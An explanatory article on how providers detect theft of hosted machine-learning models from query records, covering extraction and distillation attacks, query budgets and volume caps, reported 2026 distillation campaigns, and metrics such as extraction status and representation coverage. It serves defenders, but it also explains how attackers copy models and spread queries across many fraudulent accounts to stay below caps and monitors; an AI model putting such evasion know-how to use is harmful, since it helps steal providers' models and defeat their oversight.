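# Detecting model theft from query records in cloud AI services: budgets, alert thresholds and the timing of checks

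## How a model is copied through its query interface, and what the provider sees

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model, or of some of its abilities, from its answers to queries. The usual target is a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers and is reached over the internet. A customer sends an input through a programming interface (an API), receives the model's output, and typically pays per query. The model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, stay on the server, but the customer can store the outputs and train a second model on them. The provider sees every query and can search its records for signs of extraction. To do so, it must choose what to measure, what value triggers an alert and how often to check, and it must accept that some alerts will flag honest customers.

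*Model Extraction*, a short guide entry from the American research organisation RAND, rates the attack as low to moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. The attack is easiest where the provider has set no access controls or query limits. The attacker can train an imitation product at a fraction of the original cost, or search the copy for weaknesses before attacking the original.

### Training a substitute on the answers

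How much an answer reveals about the model depends on the answer's form. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, may return only a label such as "spam". Many services also return the probability the model assigns to each label. A language model returns text, sometimes pages of it. Some services return extra detail. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, worked with decision trees on BigML, a commercial machine-learning-as-a-service (MLaaS) platform. A decision tree classifies an input by a chain of simple tests that ends at a leaf, and BigML's answers included both the leaf and the label.

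The attacker collects or invents inputs, sends them to the model, and stores each one with its answer. These pairs replace a labelled training set, which can be expensive to obtain legitimately. For example, a model that detects illness may require data from costly clinical trials and private health records. The attacker then trains a substitute model, also called a surrogate, student or clone, on the pairs.

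Success, for a classifier, means agreement with the original. Kesarwani and colleagues take a set of test inputs, run both models on it, and compute

R_test = (test inputs on which the two models differ) / (all test inputs).

Agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, is 1 − R_test. A second measure, 1 − R_unif, is agreement on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values. It is included because a copy may match the original on ordinary inputs and go wrong on unusual ones. Agreement differs from accuracy. If the original answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly, a perfect copy repeats its ten mistakes, so it scores 100 per cent on agreement and 90 per cent on accuracy.

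### Exact recovery, imitation and distillation

The simplest models can be copied exactly. Logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no prediction, multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone can reverse the conversion, so each returned probability gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with 20 features has 21 unknowns, and 21 suitably different queries determine them all. Kesarwani and colleagues, citing an attack that Florian Tramèr and others published in 2016, put the number of queries needed at roughly the number of features. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, give one to four queries per parameter. If the service returns only labels, the attacker cannot form these equations, because a label shows only which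 side of a boundary the input is on. The 2016 attack also worked on decision trees, using leaf identifiers to reconstruct the tree's rules one leaf at a time.

Deep neural networks are harder to copy by equation-solving. Researchers have recovered the exact weights of some of them, but Zhao and colleagues judge the method impractical at large scale. An attacker who wants only a classifier's behaviour can instead train a substitute until it agrees with the original often enough. The main difficulty is finding useful inputs to send. According to the survey, inputs from the original's own field give the closest copies. Unrelated inputs also work but usually require more queries. Attackers can also generate synthetic inputs without any real data, though these require more computation and may give a poorer copy. Attackers had copied image classifiers with unrelated pictures well before 2025, and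 in 2020 Krishna and colleagues imitated services built on BERT, an early language model. Unlike equation-solving, imitation has no particular query that completes the copy. The substitute improves gradually, so a provider trying to detect theft has to decide how close a copy it will tolerate.

Copying a language model this way is called distillation. A developer prompts one model and trains another on the responses, and can choose prompts that target particular skills, such as programming, without copying the rest of the model's abilities. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six such methods under equal conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to copy one with 70 billion. Each method was limited to 1,000 queries and received only text in return.

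Strict agreement is of little use here, because two good replies to the same prompt seldom match word for word. Liu and colleagues replaced it with two measures. Capability is the average accuracy on six public tests of knowledge and reasoning. Fidelity is a similarity score between the two models' replies to the same 3,000 prompts, on a scale where unrelated texts score around zero. A method that kept only the bare answer from each reply reached an accuracy of 61.05 per cent with a fidelity of 0.073. Another, which trained on full replies to templated and follow-up questions, had the highest fidelity, 0.349, but a slightly lower accuracy, 59.10 per cent. A substitute can thus solve the same problems as the original without giving similar replies. The smaller Llama was already a finished assistant when training began, and the results include no score for it before training, so the figures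 are more useful for comparing the methods than for measuring how much ability came from the original.

Some uses of a language model's output resemble copying even less. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four uses. A developer can have the stronger model write training examples, or elicit its step-by-step reasoning, and train on either. The developer can also have it clean a data set or grade the attempts of a model in training. In the last two cases, the developer collects judgments rather than text to imitate, so a test of how closely the new model's replies resemble the original's could miss the stronger model's contribution entirely.

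Distillation is legitimate in itself. Companies distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Black Forest Labs did with its premium image generator. OpenAI and other developers offer customers tools for distilling custom models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. Adversarial distillation means training another model on a provider's outputs in violation of the provider's terms. CNAS, which studies national security, reserves the term for unauthorised extraction that serves foreign adversaries. The broader definition is more useful to a provider because a domestic rival's queries may look exactly like a foreign rival's.

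Besides extraction through queries, Zhao and colleagues cover attacks that infer a model's structure from power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or memory timing, and attacks on the gradients (the correction signals of training) that participants exchange when they train a model jointly. These attacks may leave no trace in a query log. For language models, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) separates the copying of abilities from the extraction of training data and the theft of prompts. The survey by Zhao and colleagues divides defenses into detection during querying, prevention (which includes distorting answers or capping the number of queries), and ownership checks, which look for a hidden mark in a suspect model after the fact. Some schemes combine several of these. Detection leaves honest customers' answers undistorted, but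 those customers can trigger alerts. According to the survey, all monitoring methods face the difficulty of balancing catching attackers against flagging legitimate users.

### Owner, host and customer

Kesarwani and colleagues describe a cloud setting with three parties. The owner trains a model and deploys it on a cloud platform. The host, a cloud company, runs the model and answers queries from the customer. The host also operates the monitor, a program that examines queries and answers for signs of extraction. The owner gives the host a threshold, in per cent, for how much extraction is tolerable. The owner also provides a validation set, a sample of labelled inputs that resembles the training data, but keeps the training data itself. The monitor needs at least a partial view of the model, and its estimates improve with a fuller one. The owner receives a warning when a customer, or a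 group of customers whose queries the monitor has pooled, passes the threshold.

When a developer serves its own model directly, as Anthropic does with Claude, the owner and the host are the same company. They separate again when customers use the model through a cloud service. A request to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service goes to Amazon, and CNAS points out that Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon also promises its customers that it will not share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. The 2017 design relied on the host reporting to the owner, and it is uncertain how much of the evidence behind a warning the owner could inspect under such a promise. The two companies' incentives also differ, because a developer's business depends on keeping its lead, while a cloud company sells many developers' models and can prosper whichever developer is ahead.

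### What the record holds and what it lacks

A host that looks for extraction has a good deal to work with. CNAS sorts the evidence into four groups:

- prompts and answers, which may show that a customer is collecting reasoning steps or generating training examples in bulk;
- identity, including the account's age, email address, payment method and billing address;
- network data, such as the address from which a request comes and whether it fits the country of registration;
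- behaviour over time, such as the volume of requests, templates that recur across accounts, and a sudden move to a new model on its release.

These groups are not equally reliable. Resellers and proxy services can replace a customer's identity and network data with their own, and can mix that customer's requests with those of many others. The prompt still has to reach the model, so the provider can see its content even when it can't tell who wrote it.

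The provider cannot see the substitute model, because the attacker trains it on their own machines after receiving the answers. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, four of the six methods used the same queries and answers and differed only in how they trained on them. These four methods would have left identical logs, but their substitutes ranged from 55.80 to 61.12 per cent in accuracy and from 0.148 to 0.338 in fidelity. No calculation on the log could have told the best of them from the worst. A monitor can estimate how much a customer could learn from the answers, given some assumption about how the customer trains.

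The provider also cannot see why a query was sent. In the same benchmark, 80 per cent of the pool from which those four methods drew consisted of prompts that real users had typed to chatbots, so most of the attack queries, read individually, looked like ordinary use. A firm that tests a model on thousands of exam questions before buying it, or that distils with permission, can also leave a record much like a thief's.

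A monitor therefore relies on a proxy measure. In the general form given by Zhao and colleagues, a function f takes the customer's queries Q and the model M and returns a number, and the monitor raises an alert if f(Q, M) > τ, where τ is the alert threshold. Any function that can serve as f is called an extraction metric.

### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Such a monitor can fail by staying silent about an extraction or by accusing a legitimate customer. Suppose that a provider has 1,010 accounts, of which 10 are extracting the model, and that a check of every account gives these counts:

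| | Alert | No alert | Total | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting accounts | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8/10 = 80% |
| Legitimate accounts | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| All accounts | 28 | 982 | 1,010 | |

The detection rate is the share of extraction cases that raise an alert, here 80 per cent; the other 20 per cent are missed. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that raise an alert, here 2 per cent. Each rate is a share of the cases in one row of the table, so neither gives the probability that an alert is correct. Extraction is rare in this example, so 20 of the 28 alerts are wrong.

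Rates also depend on the unit being scored. The cases in the table are accounts, but a monitor may instead score single requests, or windows, which are sets of queries scored together. A false-positive rate of 2 per cent per window can be far higher per account, because a busy customer's queries fill many windows in a month. Liu and colleagues use windows of 50 queries. They had 20 such windows from each attack they tested but only four held-out windows of legitimate traffic, so their false-positive rate could take no value between 0 and 25 per cent. A reported rate of zero there means that none of the four windows was flagged, which is weak evidence for any claim about thousands of customers.

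Experimenters can fill in every cell of such a table because they know which traffic they generated as an attack. A live provider knows only the bottom row. Its staff can investigate the 28 alerts and find most of the 20 false alarms, which gives a fair idea of the false-positive rate. The two missed extractions are among 982 accounts that nobody has a reason to examine. To estimate its detection rate, the provider has to stage its own extractions, and the estimate holds for attackers who behave like the staged ones. CNAS similarly cautions that the figures for the campaigns Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have made public cover only what the companies detected and chose to disclose.

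## The query budget: what counting queries can and cannot show

The simplest extraction metric is the number of queries a customer has sent. To judge that number, a provider has to compare it with a query budget, which can mean two things. The needed budget is the number of queries an attacker must send to obtain a copy of a given quality. The allowed budget is the number the provider is willing to answer, which it sets with a volume cap, a limit on one account's total queries in a stated period, such as 10,000 a day.

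A rate limit caps how fast an account can send queries, but not how many it can send in total. At 60 queries a minute, one account can send 86,400 queries in a day and about 2.6 million in 30 days. The attacker stores every answer, so going slowly takes longer but loses no data. A daily cap has a milder form of the same weakness because it resets every day, so an account limited to 10,000 queries a day can still send 300,000 in 30 days.

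### How many queries a copy needs

A linear model such as logistic regression takes the fewest queries to copy, roughly one per feature. Even a model with 1,000 features takes only about 1,000. An honest customer may send that many in a morning, so no workable query cap protects such a model as long as it returns probabilities.

Stealing a neural network takes more queries, and the number depends on the attack. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a detector of the same name, treats the budget as a limit on the attacker. In its general scheme, the attacker uses the partly trained substitute model to design further inputs, and repeats this until the budget runs out. Attackers have reasons to use fewer queries, since a long attack is easier to notice, hosted services charge for each prediction, and real inputs may be hard to collect.

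Juuti and colleagues copied two kinds of small image classifier, one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. The digit network had about 486,000 parameters. An earlier attack on the same kinds of image had used up to 6,400 queries, and they used more than 100,000. Agreement with the original rose as follows.

| Inputs sent | Handwritten digits (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43 classes) |
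|---|---|---|
| 5 real images per class | 50 queries: about 70% | 215 queries: about 18% |
| 10 real images per class | 100 queries: 82.9% | 430 queries: 32.0% |
| 50 real images per class | 500 queries: 93% | 2,150 queries: 47% |
| 10 real images per class, then synthetic ones | 102,400 queries: 97.9% | about 110,000 queries: 62.5% |

For the digits, 500 queries produced a fair copy, but the last five percentage points took about 200 times as many. This was partly because nearly all the extra queries were synthetic images, which improved the copy less than real ones did. On traffic signs, one synthetic method needed about 110,000 queries to reach 47.6 per cent, only slightly above the result from 2,150 real images.

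Attacks that send the same number of queries can also produce very different copies. Three attacks on the digit classifier each sent 102,400 queries and reached 6.3, 95.1 and 97.9 per cent agreement. The 6.3 per cent attack used no real images and started from random points.

The query budget also depends on the attacker's purpose. Some attackers want a copy in order to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Juuti and colleagues used a copy of a digit classifier to make such images, each aimed at a chosen wrong class, and tried them on the original. After 100 queries, 6.5 per cent worked. After 102,400 queries, about 39 per cent did, although the copy's agreement with the original had risen only from 82.9 to 97.9 per cent. An attacker who wants to fool the original therefore has good reason to continue past the point where someone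 who wants a free digit reader could stop.

For language models, the evidence on budgets comes mostly from what companies say attackers took, usually counted in exchanges (one prompt with its answer). At the low end, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google described a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* reports that by September 2026 Google was saying some coordinated campaigns exceeded 100 million prompts.

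In practice, campaigns have thus collected hundreds of thousands to millions of exchanges, but distillation may need far fewer. Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that distillation in its own research brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gives no figure. The 1,000-query experiments by Liu and colleagues do not show how many are needed either, because they include no score from before training.

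Attackers may also collect more transcripts than they need to copy a model once. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese company Alibaba used the transcripts it collected for three successive versions of its Qwen models. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, made over 3 million exchanges in ten days, most of them to clean text it had already extracted. A developer that wants to copy only one narrow skill might need far fewer exchanges.

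Query counts are hard to compare across kinds of model because the answers differ so much in size. A label chosen from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 102,400 labels carry at most about 42 kilobytes. One long answer from a language model can be a good part of that size. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) have been extracted across millions of exchanges since late 2024. A cap on tokens would reflect how much a customer takes from a language model better than a cap on queries, though it would have the same difficulties.

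### The campaigns that companies reported in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI counted traffic on their own services, and outsiders cannot check the logs or make their own counts. The figures are claims by interested parties, because both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic also used its first disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had been used for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the exchanges to three Chinese laboratories: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. It said it had high confidence in each attribution, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

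Anthropic's September report describes a different arrangement, in which Moonshot forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude and showed those users Claude's answers. The report says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least part of this traffic and extracted training data from it, so the number of requests that ended up in training may be lower. Most of the prompts would have looked like ordinary use, because ordinary users wrote them.

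OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to obtain its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that the company leaves out of the final answer. The activity began at low volume in early July. The Tribune reported that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern. OpenAI traced related prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users. It attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether all the operators were a single actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution.

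Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The denial predates both September disclosures and concerns the origin of one model, so it does not address the account counts. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes the denial more broadly, as covering how Moonshot developed its models.

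The table below shows the average number of queries per account for each campaign. It includes three further campaigns, by Alibaba, Zhipu and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign, as the company describes it | Queries | Accounts | Period | Average per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: three laboratories | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not stated | about 670 | unknown |
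| Anthropic, September: Moonshot relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 56 | about 6 |
| OpenAI, September: extraction pattern | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 days | at most 4 | at most 2 |
| Anthropic, September: Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | at most about 860 | at most about 860 |
| Anthropic, September: Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 2,800 | about 280 |
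| Anthropic, September: Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 270 | about 13 |

The rows do not all count the same thing. OpenAI's 16,000 covers only requests that matched the pattern, and the same users may have sent many others. The Zhipu average assumes that all 770,609 exchanges went through the 273 accounts, which Anthropic implies but does not state. The number of accounts in a long campaign may include banned ones and their replacements, in which case each account was active for only part of the period.

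Some extraction does not appear in such counts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. SenseTime could train on the answers without sending the queries, which users had written for their own purposes. The advisory from the three American agencies also describes attackers spreading requests over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point, so each provider counts only some of the requests.

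### A volume cap against these campaigns

Suppose a provider allows each account 10,000 queries a day. A retailer that sorts incoming messages by topic needs to send 50,000, so the cap cuts off this legitimate customer a fifth of the way through its work. The average account in every campaign in the table, including Alibaba's at its peak, stays far below the cap, so the extraction gets through.

Changing the cap doesn't help much. A cap of 1,000 queries a day is still above the average per account in every campaign with a known daily figure. To restrict the average account in the Moonshot relay, the cap would have to be below six a day, which a person asking a few follow-up questions would reach in a morning. If the provider raises the cap to 50,000 to keep serving the retailer, every account gets the same allowance. A running total would also mislead, because the retailer passes 300,000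 queries in six days, while the whole relay took ten days to send that many.

This comparison rests on averages, which can conceal large differences between accounts. Anthropic's February average was 670 exchanges per account, but Moonshot's share was 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts. If that means between 200 and 1,000 accounts, they averaged between 3,400 and 17,000 exchanges each, or 5 to 25 times the overall average. The relay's traffic could have been even more uneven. Its 300,000 requests come to 30,000 a day, which three accounts could have sent at 10,000 each while the other 5,377 sent none. A cap of 1,000 a day per account would then have stopped nine-tenths of the traffic, at least until the operators used their spare accounts. Anthropic's totals do not rule this out, and only query counts for each account would show whether it happened.

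An attacker can rearrange traffic, however, so a provider should also ask what the accounts could carry between them. If an attacker has N accounts for T days and the cap is c queries per account per day, the most the attacker can collect is N × c × T. A campaign that wants B queries fits under the cap whenever

c ≥ B / (N × T).

The right-hand side is the average number of queries per account per day. A daily cap per account below this average must reduce the campaign's total, however evenly the attacker spreads the queries. Even if the real traffic was uneven, a cap above the average can at most force the attacker to redistribute queries across accounts and days. With 5,380 accounts, ten days and a cap of 10,000 per account per day, the relay could have sent 538 million requests, about 1,800 times what it sent.

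The formula assumes that all N accounts are available for the whole period. Bans reduce the capacity, and replacement accounts restore some of it. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A cap on the accounts' combined queries would work however the queries were spread among them, but the provider would first have to establish which accounts belong together.

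### What a cap is still good for

A cap does limit what one account can take, which matters when a customer's credentials are stolen. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case reported by Google's threat researchers, in which someone with stolen API keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. At that pace, a cap of 10,000 calls a day on the victim's account would have taken effect within about ten minutes and, at the average price per call, held the bill to around $20,000. A rate limit of 60 calls a minute would have let through at most 28,800 calls in eight hours. The calls fed a service that resold access, and the researchers did not describe them as extraction. But Anthropic says that the proxy services used by distillers also rely on stolen keys and often save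 the exchanges that pass through them, so the same limits can reduce what a distiller gets from one theft.

Caps are also easy to enforce, because the provider needs only one counter per account and does not have to read prompts or train a classifier. A cloud host that has promised its customers confidentiality can enforce a cap without showing their inputs to the model's developer. The provider can also announce the limit in advance and raise it for customers it has checked, such as the retailer with 50,000 queries a day. This removes much of the harm to honest customers, though anyone who steals the retailer's key gets its higher limit.

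A third benefit of a cap is that an attacker has to obtain more accounts. Rearranging the formula gives the minimum number, N = B / (c × T). To collect 16 million exchanges in 30 days, an attacker needs at least 54 accounts under a cap of 10,000 a day, 534 under a cap of 1,000, and 5,334 under a cap of 100. Each extra account needs an identity and a means of payment, and gives the provider another registration to examine. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers exploited most.

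Lowering the daily cap hinders small attackers most. Someone with a single account who wants 102,400 answers from an image classifier needs 11 days under a cap of 10,000 a day and 103 days under a cap of 1,000, and by then the provider may have detected the attack or replaced the model. The operators of the 2026 campaigns already had thousands of accounts, more than they would have needed under a cap of 1,000 a day for most of the totals in the table. Accounts do not seem to have become scarce since. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace of such activity had risen significantly over the summer. A cap low enough to hinder operations of this size would also restrict ordinary users.

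Counting can reveal more if the provider counts only certain requests. The activity OpenAI reported amounted to no more than four requests per user over two days, which would hardly register in a count of everything those users sent. OpenAI found 16,000 such requests by searching for a particular pattern in them. To count this way, a provider has to examine what customers ask and what the model answers, as well as how often they ask.

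## Metrics of how much a customer could already have learned

A provider that examines the queries and answers themselves can estimate how good a copy a customer could train from them. Two customers' sets of 5,000 queries could yield copies of very different quality if one customer sent near-identical inputs all month and the other tried every category the model can predict. Extraction status expresses this estimate as a percentage of the original model. Kesarwani and colleagues proposed the metric for decision trees and gave two methods of computing it.

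### Status from information gain

In the information-gain method, the monitor trains its own decision tree on all of a customer's queries and the model's answers, as a thief would. It then compares how well this tree and the owner's tree separate the classes in the owner's validation set.

Entropy measures how mixed a set is. If a share p_i of the items in a set S belongs to class i, then

Entropy(S) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

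A set with only one class has an entropy of 0, and a set split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. A tree T sorts the items of S into its leaves, and S_l is the group that ends at leaf l. The tree's information gain is the entropy that this sorting removes:

Gain(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|S_l| / |S|) × Entropy(S_l),

where |S| is the number of items in S and the sum runs over the leaves. The status of customer u is

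Status_u = 100 × Gain(S, T_u) / Gain(S, T_O),

where T_u is the tree trained on the customer's queries and T_O is the owner's tree.

Suppose the validation set holds 100 emails, 50 of them spam, so its entropy is 1 bit. The customer's tree has two leaves. One receives 45 spam and 5 ordinary emails, and the other receives 5 spam and 45 ordinary ones. Each leaf has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the owner's tree gains 0.80 bits on the same emails, the status is 0.53 / 0.80, or 66 per cent.

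This customer's tree sorts 90 of the 100 emails correctly, so a status of 66 per cent does not mean the copy is right two-thirds of the time. For the same emails and owner's tree, the two scales compare as follows.

| Emails sorted correctly | Contents of the two leaves | Gain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 25/25 and 25/25 | 0 bits | 0% |
| 70 of 100 | 35/15 and 15/35 | 0.12 bits | 15% |
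| 80 of 100 | 40/10 and 10/40 | 0.28 bits | 35% |
| 90 of 100 | 45/5 and 5/45 | 0.53 bits | 66% |
| 96 of 100 | 48/2 and 2/48 | 0.76 bits | 95% |

An owner who wants a warning before a copy reaches 80 per cent accuracy would need a threshold of about 35 here.

The formula can also overstate what a customer has learned when the validation set is small. If the customer's tree had 100 leaves and each email landed in a leaf of its own, every leaf would be pure. The gain would be the full 1 bit and the status 125 per cent, even if the tree labelled many of the emails wrongly. Kesarwani and colleagues used validation sets of 5 to 10 per cent of each dataset, which for their smallest, with 412 records, is between 21 and 41 items spread over five classes. To check the validation set's quality, they suggest that the owner train a tree on that set alone and compute what share of the entropy in the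 full training data this tree removes. If the share is low, the owner should have little confidence in any status computed from that set.

### Status from the range of inputs covered

The information-gain method requires the monitor to keep every query and retrain a tree as queries accumulate, which takes a lot of storage and computation when there are many customers. In the coverage method, the monitor stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature among the customer's queries that reached each leaf of the owner's tree.

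Each test on the path to a leaf limits one feature, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box. The stored ranges describe a smaller box inside it, where the owner's tree always gives the same answer. A customer who knows that two queries reached the same leaf therefore also knows the answer to every input between them.

The volume of the smaller box is the product of the lengths of its ranges. The monitor adds up these volumes for all leaves of a class, divides by the volume that the class occupies in the owner's tree, and weights the result by p_i, the class's share of the training data:

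Status = 100 × Σ p_i × (volume covered in class i) / (total volume of class i).

Suppose a leaf covers ages from 0 to 50 and incomes from 0 to 100, a volume of 5,000. Two queries, one at age 5 and income 10 and the other at age 45 and income 90, span a box of 40 × 80 = 3,200, or 64 per cent of the leaf. A third query inside that box does not raise the percentage. A leaf reached by only one query counts as zero, although the customer has learned an answer there.

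Volume depends strongly on the number of features. A customer who has covered 90 per cent of the range of every feature in every leaf has a status of 81 per cent if the model has two features, 28 per cent if it has 12, and 2 per cent if it has 37. The same threshold would therefore be strict for a model with few features and useless for one with many.

| | Information gain | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
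| Stored for each customer | every query and answer | two numbers per leaf and feature |
| With 12 features, 100 leaves and a million queries | 12 million feature values, plus the answers | 2,400 numbers |
| Work for an update | train a tree on all queries so far | compare the new query with one leaf's ranges |
| Features it handles | continuous and categorical | continuous only |
| Needed from the owner | a validation set and the gain of the owner's tree | the leaf each query reaches, and each class's share and volume |

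Categorical features, such as a person's home state, have no length, so the coverage method cannot give them a volume.

### Tests on four BigML models

Kesarwani and colleagues tested both methods on four decision trees hosted by BigML. The largest dataset had 191,283 tax records with 37 features, and its tree predicted one of 51 classes, mostly American states. The other trees predicted how happy survey respondents were, whether Gmail would mark an email as important, and how people liked their steak. A simulated attacker sent either random inputs or the queries used in path-finding, the 2016 attack on decision trees. As the queries accumulated, the researchers compared the status with how often the copy agreed with the original on test data.

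Under the path-finding attack, agreement rose steadily, but the information-gain status started well above it and matched it better only after many queries. The attack uses each answer only to establish the rules of the current leaf, while the monitor trained a tree on all the answers and could generalise from them. The early status was too high for this attacker's copy, though it may have been a fair estimate of what a better learner could have done with the same answers. The monitor's tree was sometimes a worse copy than the attacker's, because the attack's queries were distributed differently from the training data.

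The coverage status followed the copy's agreement more closely under both attacks, since it depends more on the span of the queries than on how they are distributed within it. The researchers could not apply it to one of the four datasets, which had several categorical features. They show all these comparisons as curves, do not give an average error, and claim only that the status gives approximate information.

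Every simulated customer in the study was an attacker, so the study gives no false-positive rate. A provider cannot use it to estimate how many honest accounts would exceed a threshold low enough to catch the path-finding attack.

In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) later tested the tree-based monitor on another kind of model, a logistic regression that filters spam. When the copy agreed with the original on 70 per cent of test inputs, the tree-based monitor showed a status of 29 per cent and the researchers' own method showed 61 per cent. At 90 per cent agreement, the figures were 60 and 82 per cent. An owner with a threshold of 60 per cent would therefore have received a warning from the researchers' method after about half as many queries as from the tree-based monitor.

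The gap between the tree's reading of 60 and the 90 per cent agreement may largely reflect the difference between the scales, since a tree with 90 per cent accuracy has a status of 66 in the email example above. The models are also mismatched. The boundary of a logistic regression can run at a slant across several features, while a tree tests one feature at a time and has to approximate the slant in small steps. Solving equations also takes far too few queries for the monitor's tree to learn much from them.

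Yan and colleagues use the training data instead of a proxy tree. Their monitor computes how strongly each query and its answer correlate with the training records, converts the correlation into an amount of information, and subtracts what the customer's earlier queries had already revealed. For each class, it then adds up the remainders and divides the total by the information that the class contains. This works for any type of classifier, but the monitor needs access to the training data, which the owner in the 2017 design keeps from the host.

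### Honest customers and efficient thieves

Extraction status measures what a customer could copy, whether or not they want to copy anything. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, simulated a legitimate customer who sent 10,000 ordinary images of handwritten digits to a classifier with 99.4 per cent accuracy. They trained a copy on the answers this customer received, and it reached 98.4 per cent. An accurate monitor would have reported a nearly complete extraction by someone who had only used the service as intended. A high status is therefore a reason to look at an account, but evidence of theft has to come from elsewhere.

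The status can also be too low, because some attackers learn more from an answer than the monitor does. Dziedzic and colleagues tested a semi-supervised attack, in which the thief trains on the answered images and on others that the model never labelled. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 8,000 answers and 8,000 unlabelled images gave a copy with 91.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.7 per cent for conventional training on 9,000 answers. The semi-supervised copy also used a different network, which may explain some of the gap. For handwritten digits, 100 answers were enough for 98 per cent accuracy.

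A monitor that trains its proxy conventionally would miss most of this. If the provider instead trained the proxy by the best known method, it would overestimate what most customers could do, and honest customers would have a higher status too.

### Coverage in a neural network

Kesarwani and colleagues left neural networks, and the search for suitable proxy models, to future work. A neural network has no leaves whose ranges a monitor could store, but it turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually have similar representations. Later researchers measured how much of the space of representations a customer's queries had covered.

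In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) studied encoders, models that return the representation itself. They divided the representation space into 4,096 regions, or buckets, and tracked the share that each customer's queries had filled. Customers with a single task, such as reading house numbers, filled less than 30 per cent of the buckets with 50,000 queries. About 100,000 varied photographs from ImageNet filled 80 per cent.

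Their system adds random noise to a customer's answers instead of raising an alert, and the noise grows steeply with coverage. With the settings they chose, the noise level is about 0.0002 at 30 per cent coverage, 0.03 at 60 and 1.0 at 80. A level of 0.5 is enough to reduce the accuracy of a classifier built on the answers to chance level. A copy trained on 100,000 ImageNet answers scored 12 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the defence and 68 per cent without it. The legitimate customer's accuracy fell only from 90.4 to 90.2 per cent.

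These results depend on honest customers keeping to narrow tasks. A photo archive that indexes whatever its users upload would fill the buckets much as a thief does, so its outputs would get the noise too. A thief who wants the encoder for one narrow task would receive almost none.

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) computes coverage separately for each class of a classifier. It maps the representations to a plane, where the training examples of each class form a cluster, and draws a circle around the cluster's centre with a radius equal to the examples' average distance from it. Each query inside the circle adds a small disc, unless the disc would overlap an earlier one. A disc at the centre counts for about 85 per cent of its area and one at the edge for 25 per cent, because central examples had trained better copies in a preliminary test. The status of a class is the total weighted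 area of its discs divided by the area of the circle. When the status exceeds a threshold, the provider sends false probabilities designed to make the thief's copy worse. It designs them using shadow models, which are trained on parts of the training data and stand in for the unseen copy.

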